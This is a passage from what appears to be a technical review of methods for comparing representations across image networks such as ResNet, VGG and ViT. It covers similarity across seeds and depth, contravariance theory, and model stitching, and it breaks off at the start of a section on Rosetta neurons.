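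These networks were trained by contrastive learning on 64×64-pixel images, not as ImageNet-1k classifiers. Contrastive learning uses no labels and trains a network to give different views of one image similar representations. If the effect also holds for classifiers, a linear comparison of ResNet and ViT block outputs could understate how much the blocks have in common, because a ResNet block ends with a ReLU and a ViT block does not.

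### The missing AlexNet maps

Results for copies of AlexNet would be most useful alongside a layer-by-layer comparison of AlexNet with a ResNet or a ViT, but searches of the literature found none. The closest work, by Kamitani, compares eight layers from each of the three networks with brain regions instead of with one another. A thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), analyses how densely images are packed in the layers of AlexNet, VGG19, ViT and iGPT (a transformer that predicts pixels), one network at a time.

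VGG is the best available stand-in for AlexNet. Both are plain stacks of convolutions followed by fully connected layers, but VGG is much deeper and its first filters are much smaller.

### How similarity changes with depth

Kapoor and colleagues presented the largest study of seeds and depth at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 from scratch for 80 epochs, with two seeds for each architecture, and several copies of ViT-B/16 for 25 epochs. They call the training data "ImageNet", which usually means ImageNet-1k.

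They compared layers using linear regression, Procrustes alignment, and one-to-one or soft matching of units, and scored each comparison by the correlation between the aligned responses on held-out images.

Between two seeds of the same convolutional network, similarity was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth on all three measures. Linear regression gave only slightly higher scores than Procrustes, so a rotation accounted for most of the difference between seeds. One-to-one matching gave lower scores, 0.72 to 0.80 in each network's best layer and 0.20 to 0.29 in its worst. Kapoor and colleagues describe the similarity of deep layers as still above 0.5, which can only apply to the more flexible measures, linear regression and Procrustes.

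Late layers agree less than early ones, but training accounts for much more of their agreement. Training raised the average Procrustes score to about 2.5 times the untrained score in the first half of the networks (a 145% increase) and about 5.9 times in the second half (a 494% increase). Since no score can exceed 1, the untrained average was at most about 0.41 in the first half and 0.17 in the second.

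The earliest convolutional layers differed from the average for the first half. Training hardly changed the similarity between seeds in these layers and sometimes reduced it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that these layers compute nearly linear functions of the image even with random weights, so they are easy to align before training.

Their use of a single central position probably strengthens this effect. At one position, VGG's first layer computes 64 channels from a window of 3×3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Two copies with random weights receive the same 27 numbers, and before the activation function, 64 random filters are normally enough to recover all of them. Linear regression would therefore align the two untrained copies perfectly. A position in a late layer depends on a much larger area through many nonlinear steps, so two random networks can differ far more there.

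Kapoor and colleagues repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen position and found essentially the same trends. The trends are therefore not peculiar to the image centre, but because a random position has a window of the same size, this check does not test the effect of window size. They also point out that using one position can underestimate similarity if two networks represent the same feature at slightly different positions.

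For ViT-B/16, they compared only the CLS token. Its similarity between seeds also fell with depth, and linear regression again scored about the same as Procrustes. This token starts out the same for every image, and Raghu and colleagues found that it changes little in the first half of a ViT. Its similarity in the early layers may therefore reflect little about the image, and the similarity of the patch tokens could vary differently with depth.

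The maps between different architectures cover only the four convolutional networks. For each pair, the best-matching layers were at similar relative depths under both Procrustes and soft matching, as they were in networks trained on CIFAR-100. This suggests that a plain convolutional network and a ResNet develop similar representations in the same order. Kapoor and colleagues compared their ViTs only with other ViTs, so their results cannot show whether a ViT block differs more from a ResNet layer than a layer from a second ResNet does.

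### Most of the similarity appears in one epoch

To find out when the agreement develops, Kapoor and colleagues calculated Procrustes scores for the convolutional networks before training and after each of the first ten epochs. Most of the increase in similarity came in the first epoch, long before accuracy stopped rising. After that epoch, it levelled off.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network, because two networks could be similar after one epoch only by being at the same point on a common path, while still far from their final representations. Similarity to the trained network also rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off, so by this measure the early representations were already close to the final ones.

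The result was the same for a pair of ResNet-50s trained with MoCo, a contrastive method that uses no class labels. It also held for ViT, except at the input to the first block, where the CLS token does not depend on the image.

One epoch is a lot of training. It covers 1.28 million images and, at the batch size of 32 that Kapoor and colleagues used for ViT, takes about 40,000 weight updates. They did not measure when in the first epoch the similarity appears. They also acknowledge that their measures may miss changes that matter for the task.

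*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* follows a ViT trained on ImageNet-1k for 120 epochs and compares its eighth layer after one epoch with every layer at other points in training. CKA captured the general trend, but individual features from the early checkpoint developed in varied ways that the single score did not show. Features may therefore keep changing even if similarity is stable after the first epoch.

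### Images unlike the training set

Networks trained from different random seeds are less similar when the test images differ from the training images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their convolutional networks on 17 sets of altered images in 16 broad classes, such as bear, bicycle and chair. Some sets contain sketches, silhouettes or outlines, and others contain photographs with inverted colours, reduced contrast, added noise or the texture of a different object.

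The early layers of two networks trained from different seeds were about as similar on these pictures as on ordinary ImageNet images, but the late layers were less similar. Late layers were more similar on image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This relationship was very weak in the first layers and became stronger with depth.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect edges and textures that occur in any picture, whereas late layers depend on features specific to the task. Errors may also contribute, since two networks that both classify an image correctly must agree on its class, but two that misclassify it may not. Under either explanation, the score between seeds depends on the images as well as the layer. A comparison of ResNet and ViT on sketches therefore needs, as a baseline, a comparison of two ResNets trained from different seeds on the same sketches.

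### Relative depth in other vision models

Layers also tend to match at similar relative depths outside convolutional networks. Mahaut and Baroni compared four large models by information imbalance (lower means more similar).

| Model | Architecture | Training task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | ImageNet classification | 304 million |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | ImageNet classification | 350 million |
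| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-supervised learning, without class labels | 1,136 million |
| iGPT | Transformer | Prediction of the next pixel | 1,362 million |

DINOv2 learned from a different and much larger image collection. Mahaut and Baroni took their test images from the ImageNet-21K validation set and do not specify whether ViT and ConvNeXt were trained on ImageNet-1k or on the full ImageNet hierarchy, so it is unclear whether any of the results come from networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

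In ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, layers best predicted other layers from the same stage (early, middle or late). In iGPT, however, all layers were similar to one another, and other models predicted them about equally well at any depth. They most resembled the early layers of the other models.

This rule is approximate. Raghu and colleagues found that ViT reaches a representation similar to ResNet's at 50–70% of ResNet's relative depth, though early layers still correspond to early layers. Because ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that borrows several features from transformers, it may match a ViT more closely than ResNet-50 would.

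#### Smooth and irregular changes

Neighbourhoods in ViT and DINOv2 changed gradually from layer to layer, but those in ConvNeXt changed irregularly. The imbalance relative to ConvNeXt's middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The standard deviation of these layer-to-layer changes was at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and below 0.05 in the other models. The irregularity remained when up to 100,000 images were used.

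Mahaut and Baroni suggest that ConvNeXt's layers specialise in different classes. They trained a linear probe for each ImageNet class at every layer and found that different classes were easiest to detect at different layers. For one class, accuracy reached 100% early on, dropped to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly jumped back up. These jumps are weak evidence because the probes were tested on only about five images of each class, a tenth of the 50 in the ImageNet validation set.

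They also propose that convolution causes the irregularity because it combines only neighbouring positions. But ConvNeXts trained with other objectives changed noticeably more smoothly, though still less smoothly than the transformers, so the training method must contribute. The result may not apply to ResNet-50, which was not tested.

#### What classifiers discard

The four models also differed in how long they kept simple properties of the image. Mahaut and Baroni selected images with high, medium or low values for edge density, colour warmth and texture, then checked how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared a category with it. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of neighbours did, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

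This share fell substantially in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. Over the same layers, the neighbours in ViT and ConvNeXt became more similar in meaning, judged by the names people gave the objects. A model that predicts pixels has to keep colour and texture, which a classifier can discard once it has identified the object.

The two classifiers have very different architectures but both lose simple image properties, so the loss seems to come from the classification task. DINOv2 also suggests this, since it has the same basic architecture as ViT but kept these properties, although its data and size also differ. If the pattern holds for networks trained on ImageNet-1k, late ResNet and ViT layers should both discard these properties, even where CKA finds little similarity between them.

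#### Matching all layers at once

Shah and Khosla developed multi-level optimal transport, a method that matches all layers of two networks at once. They applied it to DINOv2 and ViT-MAE models of several sizes, using 20,000 ImageNet validation images. Neither family consists of ImageNet-1k classifiers. ViT-MAE, for example, is a transformer trained to fill in hidden image patches.

The table gives the correlation between original and reconstructed units on held-out images for three of their ten pairs.

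| Pair | All layers together | All layers together, with rotation | Best single layer, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE Base and Large | 0.588 | 0.850 | 0.596 |
| DINOv2 Small and Large | 0.353 | 0.778 | 0.394 |
| ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Giant | 0.202 | 0.580 | 0.293 |

Without rotation, the method scored higher than separate matching for only five of the ten pairs, and early layers did not always match early layers. With rotation, it scored higher for all ten, and the layers consistently matched in order. A ViT's layers can therefore correspond by relative depth even when their individual units do not match.

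The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. For ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Large, allowing rotation lowered the score of separate matching from 0.624 to 0.283, even though the options included no rotation. The rotations may have fitted the training images too closely, or the alternating procedure may have reached a poor solution. The consistent order is the more useful result because the method does not impose it.

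### Why separately trained networks agree

Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the one-epoch result that networks are similar mainly because of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training. The competing explanation is Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve it are more likely to be alike.

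Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this principle into a set of theorems and distinguish two kinds of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match except for order and scale.

Their first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task uses the units of the earlier layer, then those units must match, which is strong alignment. For example, the rotated layers X and Y are weakly aligned before ReLU, but their axes differ, so ReLU changes them in ways that no linear map can undo. If the next layers use these changes, they will not be weakly aligned either.

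The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of matching units in a layer:

share of matching units ≥ m(ε)/d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m(ε) is the smallest number of them that a network of this design can use to reach error ε on the task. If the task requires 192 of a layer's 256 units, at least 75% of them must match. A harder task requires more units, which raises this minimum.

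A second theorem works backwards from the output. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and have no redundant units, then, apart from rare exceptions, all the earlier layers in the comparison are strongly aligned as well. The version for networks that agree only approximately is

share of matching units at layer r ≥ 1 − e² ∏L² / [(1 − θ)² d]

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is the required quality of a match (up to 1), and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back towards the input. The product ∏L² covers all the steps from the last layer to layer r.

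The guarantee can weaken quickly over many layers. If L were 2 at every step, going back seven steps from AlexNet's eighth layer to its first would multiply e² by 4⁷ = 16,384. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real networks. When the constants are greater than 1, the guarantee is weakest near the input, which is where Kapoor and colleagues found the most similarity. Their finding is consistent with the formula, which gives only a minimum, but the theory does not explain why similarity falls with depth.

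#### What each explanation predicts

If images and architecture are the main cause of the similarity, it should appear early in training, change little as accuracy improves and persist when the training task changes. The one-epoch result fits the first two predictions. The MoCo networks, which reached their similarity early without class labels, are some evidence for the third. However, contrastive learning is also a demanding task, so the MoCo result shows only that the similarity does not require class labels.

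If task difficulty is the main cause, similarity should increase as networks get closer to solving the task, and networks trained on an easier task should differ more. The levelling off after one epoch counts against the first prediction, at least for Procrustes similarity. For the second, Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained copies of a network more similar, even though their weights became more different. That work studied recurrent networks, which process sequences, on a different kind of task from image classification.

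Yamins and Nayebi do not discuss the one-epoch result in their main text. They cite the study that reported it, by Kapoor and colleagues, as support, because it found that corresponding layers match across architectures and that units match better than chance. They also cite the zippering of AlexNet copies and describe those networks as trained for ImageNet categorisation, although Thobani and colleagues trained them by contrastive learning. Kapoor and colleagues found no shared unit axes in ViT. Yamins and Nayebi answer that such axes exist inside each block but not in the residual stream.

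The two sides' claims are partly about different things. Kapoor and colleagues measured similarity during training with Procrustes, which ignores rotations, while the most distinctive prediction of contravariance theory concerns individual units. Two networks may acquire the same geometry in the first epoch because they see the same images, and their units may line up later as the task demands more of them. Calculating one-to-one matching scores after each epoch would test this.

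The theory also depends on unproven assumptions. Real networks may have many redundant units, which would make m(ε)/d small and the guarantee weak. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio to be moderate or high for ImageNet networks because the layers are narrow compared with the variety of the task. They suggest measuring it by removing units or retraining with narrower layers. They also assume that training does not lead networks towards the rare exceptions.

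The existing data are therefore not enough to choose between the explanations. Networks can develop most of the similarity in geometry without fully solving a task, but the task may still matter, because every trained network in the one-epoch experiments had spent an epoch learning one. A more direct test would keep the images and architecture fixed and vary only the task, for example by training copies of ResNet-50 to separate the ImageNet-1k photographs into 10, 100 or 1,000 groups, or to memorise random labels. Contravariance theory predicts that the copies become more alike as useful distinctions are added, while the explanation based on images and architecture predicts little change.

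## Stitching the layers of one network to another

Two layers can have a low CKA score even though either network could do its task with the other's representation. Stitching tests for this by feeding the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers.

### How a stitch works

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. Researchers usually stitch them as follows:

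1. Train both networks and freeze them, so that their weights no longer change.
2. Cut the sender after layer i and the receiver after layer j. Keep the sender's early part, F, and the receiver's late part, G.
3. Put a small adapter S between the two parts and train only the adapter, usually to classify the training images correctly.
4. Measure the accuracy of the combined network on held-out images and compare it with that of the intact receiver.

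For an image x, the combined network computes

h(x) = G(S(F(x)))

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) uses the term "stitching penalty" for the increase in error over the intact receiver. If the receiver is 76% accurate and the stitched network is 73% accurate, the penalty is three percentage points. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) instead reports relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's, which here is 73/76 = 96%.

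The adapter has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Between two convolutional layers, it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which computes each new channel as a weighted sum of the old channels, with the same weights at every position. Between two ViTs, the adapter applies the same linear map to every token. Bansal and colleagues checked that their adapters were weak enough by stitching an untrained sender to a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

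### Turning a feature map into tokens

Stitching a ResNet to a ViT takes several extra steps. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), which joins image generators to networks that score images, describes the general procedure as resampling the feature grid to the size the receiving network requires, flattening it into patch tokens, adding any special tokens and including the position vectors.

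ResNet-50 is easiest to stitch to ViT-B/16 after its third stage, which outputs a 14×14 grid with 1,024 channels. ViT-B/16 uses a 14×14 grid of patch tokens with 768 numbers each, so a 1×1 convolution with 1,024 × 768 weights and 768 biases (787,200 parameters in total) can connect the two without resampling.

The CLS token is harder to supply because a ResNet has no equivalent. The adapter could insert either the average of the new patch tokens or a fixed vector, though with a fixed vector the remaining ViT blocks would have to gather all the information about the class. This choice probably matters most in the second half of a ViT, where Raghu and colleagues found that the blocks mainly change the CLS token. Stitching a ViT to a ResNet is simpler because the adapter can drop the CLS token and arrange the other 196 tokens in a grid.

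### Use instead of geometry

CKA measures whether two layers place the same images close together, whereas stitching measures whether the receiver can do its task with the sender's representation. Either score can be high while the other is low. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, but an adapter can give the new columns zero weight. Conversely, shuffling the positions in a flattened layer leaves CKA unchanged, but a 1×1 convolution cannot put them back in order.

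An adapter can also undo any invertible linear change to the sender's channels. In the four-image example used to compare the measures, it could recover layer X from the stretched layer Z by dividing the second unit by three. Linear predictivity is also unaffected by such changes to the predicting layer, but it counts every error in the predicted units, whereas a stitch trained on the task is penalised only for errors that affect the receiver's output.

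Bansal and colleagues found a large difference between CKA and stitching when they compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without labels. CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty was never more than 3 points.

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connect stitching to CKA mathematically. They prove an upper limit on the extra error of a linear stitch. The limit depends on the alignment of the two layers' image-by-image tables and on how strongly the receiver's later layers can amplify a difference. Because it is only an upper limit, low alignment does not necessarily mean a large extra error, which is consistent with the ResNet-18 results.

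### Stitches between AlexNet, VGG and ResNet

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, using AlexNet-type networks. The receiver was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet-1k, with an error of 43%. The senders had similar but not identical designs and were trained on ImageNet-1k, the MIT Places dataset of scene photographs, or both. The table gives the stitching penalty in percentage points.

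| Cut after | Sender trained on ImageNet-1k | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Third convolution | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth convolution | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Fifth convolution | 7 | 9 | 22 |

When the adapter passed the channels through unchanged, the error was above 99%, so the networks were compatible only after their channels had been recombined. Li and colleagues left open whether the fourth layers of separately trained AlexNets, which have few matching channels, also differ in content. The penalty at the same depth was only 3 points, which suggests that much of the useful content is shared but distributed differently among the channels.

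In a journal article with the same title, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) extended the method to different architectures, all trained on ImageNet-1k. The intact AlexNet had an error of 42.5%, and the intact VGG-16 had 28.5%.

| Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | VGG-16 | Partly successful, but almost always clearly worse than the intact VGG-16 |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | AlexNet, second convolution to last pooling layer | Successful, with an error as low as 34.9% |
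| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Poor for most pairs of layers, but good from ResNet-50's last block to VGG-16's last pooling layer |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Error above 90% for every pair of layers |

AlexNet therefore classified images better with VGG-16's features than with its own. CKA could not have shown this, because it is symmetric and does not measure which of two layers is more useful. Lenc and Vedaldi do not report a stitch between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

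Grid size was a better predictor than depth of whether two layers were compatible. This could distort a stitching map of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The ViT has a 14×14 grid in every block, but ResNet-50 has one only in blocks 8 to 13. Those blocks might stitch best to every part of the ViT only because they need no resampling.

### Networks trained with different objectives

Bansal and colleagues stitched together ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The receiver was trained with labels. The senders learned their features without labels, by methods such as SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and used labels only to train a final linear classifier. Most of the networks had an accuracy of about 75%, though SimCLR's was 68.8%. The stitching penalty was at most about 5 points at any layer. Networks can therefore develop compatible features without class labels, at least when they share an architecture.

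Another experiment changed only the labels, keeping the images and architecture fixed. ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10 with labels that only separated animals from objects, or with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. Their early layers were then stitched to the later layers of a normally trained ResNet-18. The first half of the layers worked as well as the normal network's own, except when all the labels were random. Later layers depended more on the labels.

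A ten-class network could use early layers from a network trained on only two classes. This favours the explanation that separately trained networks have similar early layers because of the images and architecture. The contravariance principle, which attributes similarity to the difficulty of the task, fits the later layers better. However, it also predicts that individual units match, which a successful stitch does not show.

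### No ResNet-to-ViT stitch on ImageNet-1k

Searches of the literature found no experiment that stitched a frozen ResNet to a frozen ViT on ImageNet-1k, so there are no accuracies by layer pair to report. Bansal and colleagues describe no stitch between very different architectures in their main text, and they warn that stitching two architectures "can be tricky". However, *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) credits them with successful stitches of this kind, as do Csiszárik and colleagues, who specifically mention a transformer and a residual network. *NinaXander* (2026), a paper on joining language models, describes the problem as still open after Bansal and colleagues' work.

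The closest experiment is in *ReStNet* (2025), which joined the early layers of a ResNet-18 to the late layers of Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. It used ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. To build models that fit on small devices, *ReStNet* made the cut at the layer with the highest CKA that kept the network within 26.74 million parameters. Because the experiment used a single cut, it cannot show how accuracy varies between layer pairs.

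### Accuracy without similarity

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found a serious problem with using accuracy to measure similarity. They trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Where the two blocks' grids differed in size, the adapter between them either copied values to enlarge the grid or used a larger convolution to shrink it.

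They expected high accuracy only when the two blocks were at similar depths, which would appear as a diagonal line on a map. Instead, they found a filled triangle. Accuracy was high whenever

j/J ≤ i/I

where i is the sender's layer, j is the receiver's layer, and I and J are the lengths of the two networks. A late layer of the sender could therefore replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver. The same triangle appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. Stitches with untrained networks mostly failed, so the adapters were not simply learning the task.

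Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen this asymmetry within an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet-1k. Sending a late layer's output back through earlier layers reduced accuracy only a little, while skipping layers could reduce it a lot. The effect therefore also occurs outside CIFAR-10 and in networks without skip connections.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The late layer may still contain all the information the receiver needs, which could be only the class. Alternatively, the adapter may produce a pattern that never occurs in the receiver's normal operation but that the receiver still classifies correctly. For example, if the late sender layer already encodes that the image shows a dog, the adapter might only need to produce whatever early features the receiver associates with dogs.

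To test the second explanation, which they call hacking, they trained other adapters to reproduce the receiver's normal representation and compared the outputs. The adapters trained on the task usually produced representations further from the normal ones than the others did, but the difference was smaller than expected and the test was inconclusive.

### Matching the representation directly

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, propose direct matching, which trains the adapter without using the task. It minimises the average distance

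‖S(F(x)) − R(x)‖

where R(x) is the receiver's own representation at layer j. Only then do they run the result through the receiver's late layers and measure accuracy. The adapter has no incentive to produce an artificial pattern, because it never receives the class labels. Its weights can be calculated by linear regression, and Balogh and Jelasity used just 100 images.

They tested both methods on ten ResNet-18s and ten small ViTs (ViT-Ti, with 12 blocks) trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each measure rated the correct layer as the most similar, either within one network, where each layer should match itself, or between two networks trained from different seeds.

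| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two seeds | ViT-Ti, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

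With stitches trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Direct matching did not have this problem. Between two ViTs, however, no measure reliably identified the correct block, and direct matching scored by accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested the hacking explanation more directly. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal representations from unusual ones. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 means normal and stitched representations are indistinguishable and 1 means they are completely separable. Many scores for adapters trained on the task were close to 1, even when the stitched network was very accurate. This sometimes happened even when a layer was stitched to itself and the adapter initially made no change. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector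 rated its representations as normal.

The result also appeared in a modified ResNet with the same grid throughout, so differences in grid size do not explain it. In another test, with ViT-Ti networks trained on ImageNet-1k, adapters trained on the task for only five epochs could connect distant blocks with high accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity also repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt on networks trained on ImageNet-1k. These tests check whether similarity scores track probe accuracy. The values are rank correlations, where 1 is best.

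| Measure | Sensitivity, ResNet-18 | Sensitivity, ViT-Ti | Specificity, ResNet-18 | Specificity, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| PWCCA | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Procrustes | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Of these measures, only direct matching scored above 0.9 in all four columns. But these tests define function as probe accuracy, which may favour a measure also based on accuracy. They also compare networks of one architecture at a time.

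Direct matching can underestimate similarity too. It fits the receiver's whole representation, including parts that the later layers don't use, and those layers can amplify small errors in the fit. When Csiszárik and colleagues matched ResNet-20s trained from different seeds on CIFAR-10, direct matching worked well at many layers but failed at several others. Training the adapter on the receiver's outputs instead gave nearly the original accuracy at most layers.

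### Testing what both networks ignore

Two networks can classify the same photographs correctly using different clues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, developed a version of stitching that detects this by checking whether the networks also ignore the same changes to an image. It works as follows:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's early layers respond almost exactly as they do to x. Call the result x′.
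2. Show x′ to the intact receiver and record its response.
3. Train the adapter to produce this response from the sender's representation of x′.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how closely its predictions agree with the receiver's.

The sender represents x and x′ almost identically, so the adapter in effect learns to connect the sender's representation of x with the receiver's response to x′. The stitch works on ordinary images if the receiver also responds to both images alike; otherwise, the adapter learns the wrong connection and agreement falls. The targets must be the receiver's own responses rather than true labels, because x and x′ have the same label.

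The main experiments used ResNet-18s. One sender was trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class, and the receiver on the normal images. The sender relied on the pixel so heavily that it classified normal images only slightly better than chance. Standard stitching still gave high agreement at the deep layers, even with direct matching. In the invariance-aware version, agreement quickly fell to chance. It fell more gradually when the sender had been trained without labels, and least when the sender differed from the receiver only in its random seed.

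Athanasiadis and colleagues also stitched networks using training images with coloured pixels that neither network had been trained on. Standard adapters learned to exploit these pixels, while the invariance-aware version greatly reduced the effect. The main findings also held for VGG-16 and ViT-Tiny, and for ResNet-18 and ViT-Base on ImageNet-100.

The study found no single best training target for the adapter. In ViTs, matching the receiver's final predictions generally gave the highest agreement but also let the adapter exploit more unfamiliar clues. For ViT-Tiny, matching the representation at the cut was the best way to prevent this. The study acknowledges that the true similarity of two networks cannot be determined independently, so its tests rely on cases where the expected result is intuitively clear.

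### Interpreting a success or a failure

If a stitch trained on the task succeeds, the sender's layer contains enough information for the receiver to do that task after a simple linear transformation. This does not show that the two layers are at the same stage of processing, or that the networks use the same cues. Success with direct matching is stronger evidence of similarity, because the adapter has reproduced the receiver's normal representation closely enough for the receiver to work. Only the invariance-aware test also checks whether the two networks are unaffected by the same changes to the input.

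Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failed stitch can still be good evidence against functional similarity when the adapter was trained on the task, because the adapter could use any pattern that worked. This assumes that training found a good adapter, and Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* that it may not. They stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP2, two large transformers trained on much more than ImageNet-1k, and tested them on satellite photographs. With a cut after layer 2 of 24, training the adapter on the task from random weights gave 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained it to match the receiver's final features, accuracy rose to 51.7%. The networks, the cut and the type of adapter were the same, so the first result reflected a training problem rather than a lack of usable information.

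Stitching a network to itself at the same layer is a useful control, since any loss of accuracy must come from the adapter or its training. Lenc and Vedaldi found a modest loss in this test for an AlexNet-type network but do not report the test for ResNet-50, so their failed stitches from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 are hard to interpret. They suggest that VGG-16's features are incompatible because it has no skip connections. However, they started the adapters from random weights, whereas Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the direct match. Repeating the experiment from the direct match would show whether the architectures or the training caused the failure.

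*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task only if stitching works in both directions. ResNet-50's last block can replace VGG-16's last pooling layer, but no VGG-16 layer has successfully replaced a ResNet-50 layer. By this definition, the one successful stitch is not enough to call the two layers functionally similar.

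## Matching single units and visual concepts

Researchers look for single units, or combinations of units, that respond to the same things in both networks, because a CKA score does not identify what two layers have in common. If a ResNet layer and a ViT block have a score of 0.6, both might have a unit that responds to dog faces, or one might have such a unit while the other spreads the same information over hundreds.

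### Shared axes in convolutional networks but not in ViT

Matching single units only makes sense if features tend to lie along the same axes in different networks. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They matched the units of each pair one to one, then applied a random rotation to one network's responses and matched them again. The rotation keeps the layer's geometry but replaces each unit with a random mixture of all the units. If the two networks had no axes in common, the rotation would not change how well their units matched.

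The table gives the average correlation between partners in each network's worst and best layers.

| Network | Original units | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in every layer of these networks. Kapoor and colleagues report drops of 10% to 202% in ResNet-18. A score cannot fall by more than 100%, so these figures must be relative to the rotated score. In the layer with the largest drop, the original units therefore matched about three times as well as the rotated ones. The difference was less than 3% in one layer of ResNet-50.

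The rotated scores are a useful baseline. Random mixtures of units correlate at 0.58, so a high matching score alone is not evidence of shared axes. If a few directions account for most of a layer's variance, they dominate almost any mixture of its units, so mixtures from two networks will resemble each other.

In ViT-B/16, rotation made no detectable difference at any layer. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the activation function explains the contrast. After ReLU, no unit can be negative. Suppose each unit is sometimes the only active one. A rotation Q turns that pattern into a column of Q, so the rotated layer is a valid ReLU output only if Q has no negative entries. The columns of a rotation matrix are perpendicular, so if none of their entries are negative, no two columns can have non-zero entries in the same row. Each column therefore has a single non-zero entry, and Q only reorders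 the units.

This argument explains why the units of a convolutional network differ from arbitrary directions, but not why individual units in two networks represent similar features, as the drop in the table indicates. A ViT applies an activation function to the hidden units of each block's two-layer network, but not to the coordinates of the block's output tokens.

The test only compares copies of one architecture, but its result also matters for comparisons between ResNet and ViT. If two units each correlate at 0.9 with the same ResNet channel, they must correlate with each other at 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 or more. A ResNet channel that closely matched a unit in each of several ViTs would therefore make those units match one another too. Since the coordinates of two ViTs match no better than random mixtures do, a ResNet channel is unlikely to match units consistently across ViTs. Procrustes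 or linear regression is therefore better than unit matching for comparing ResNet channels with ViT tokens.

Kapoor and colleagues tested only the CLS token. Yamins and Nayebi expect shared axes inside ViT blocks, and studies have found matches for some of the hidden units there.

### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) was an early search for units with the same role in different architectures. It compared five networks that analyse images: a ResNet-50 trained with class labels, a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained without labels by the DINO method, a ViT trained without labels to fill in hidden patches (MAE), and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The paper lists ImageNet as the training data for the first four and a collection of web images and text for CLIP.

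The search uses an image generator as a common reference:

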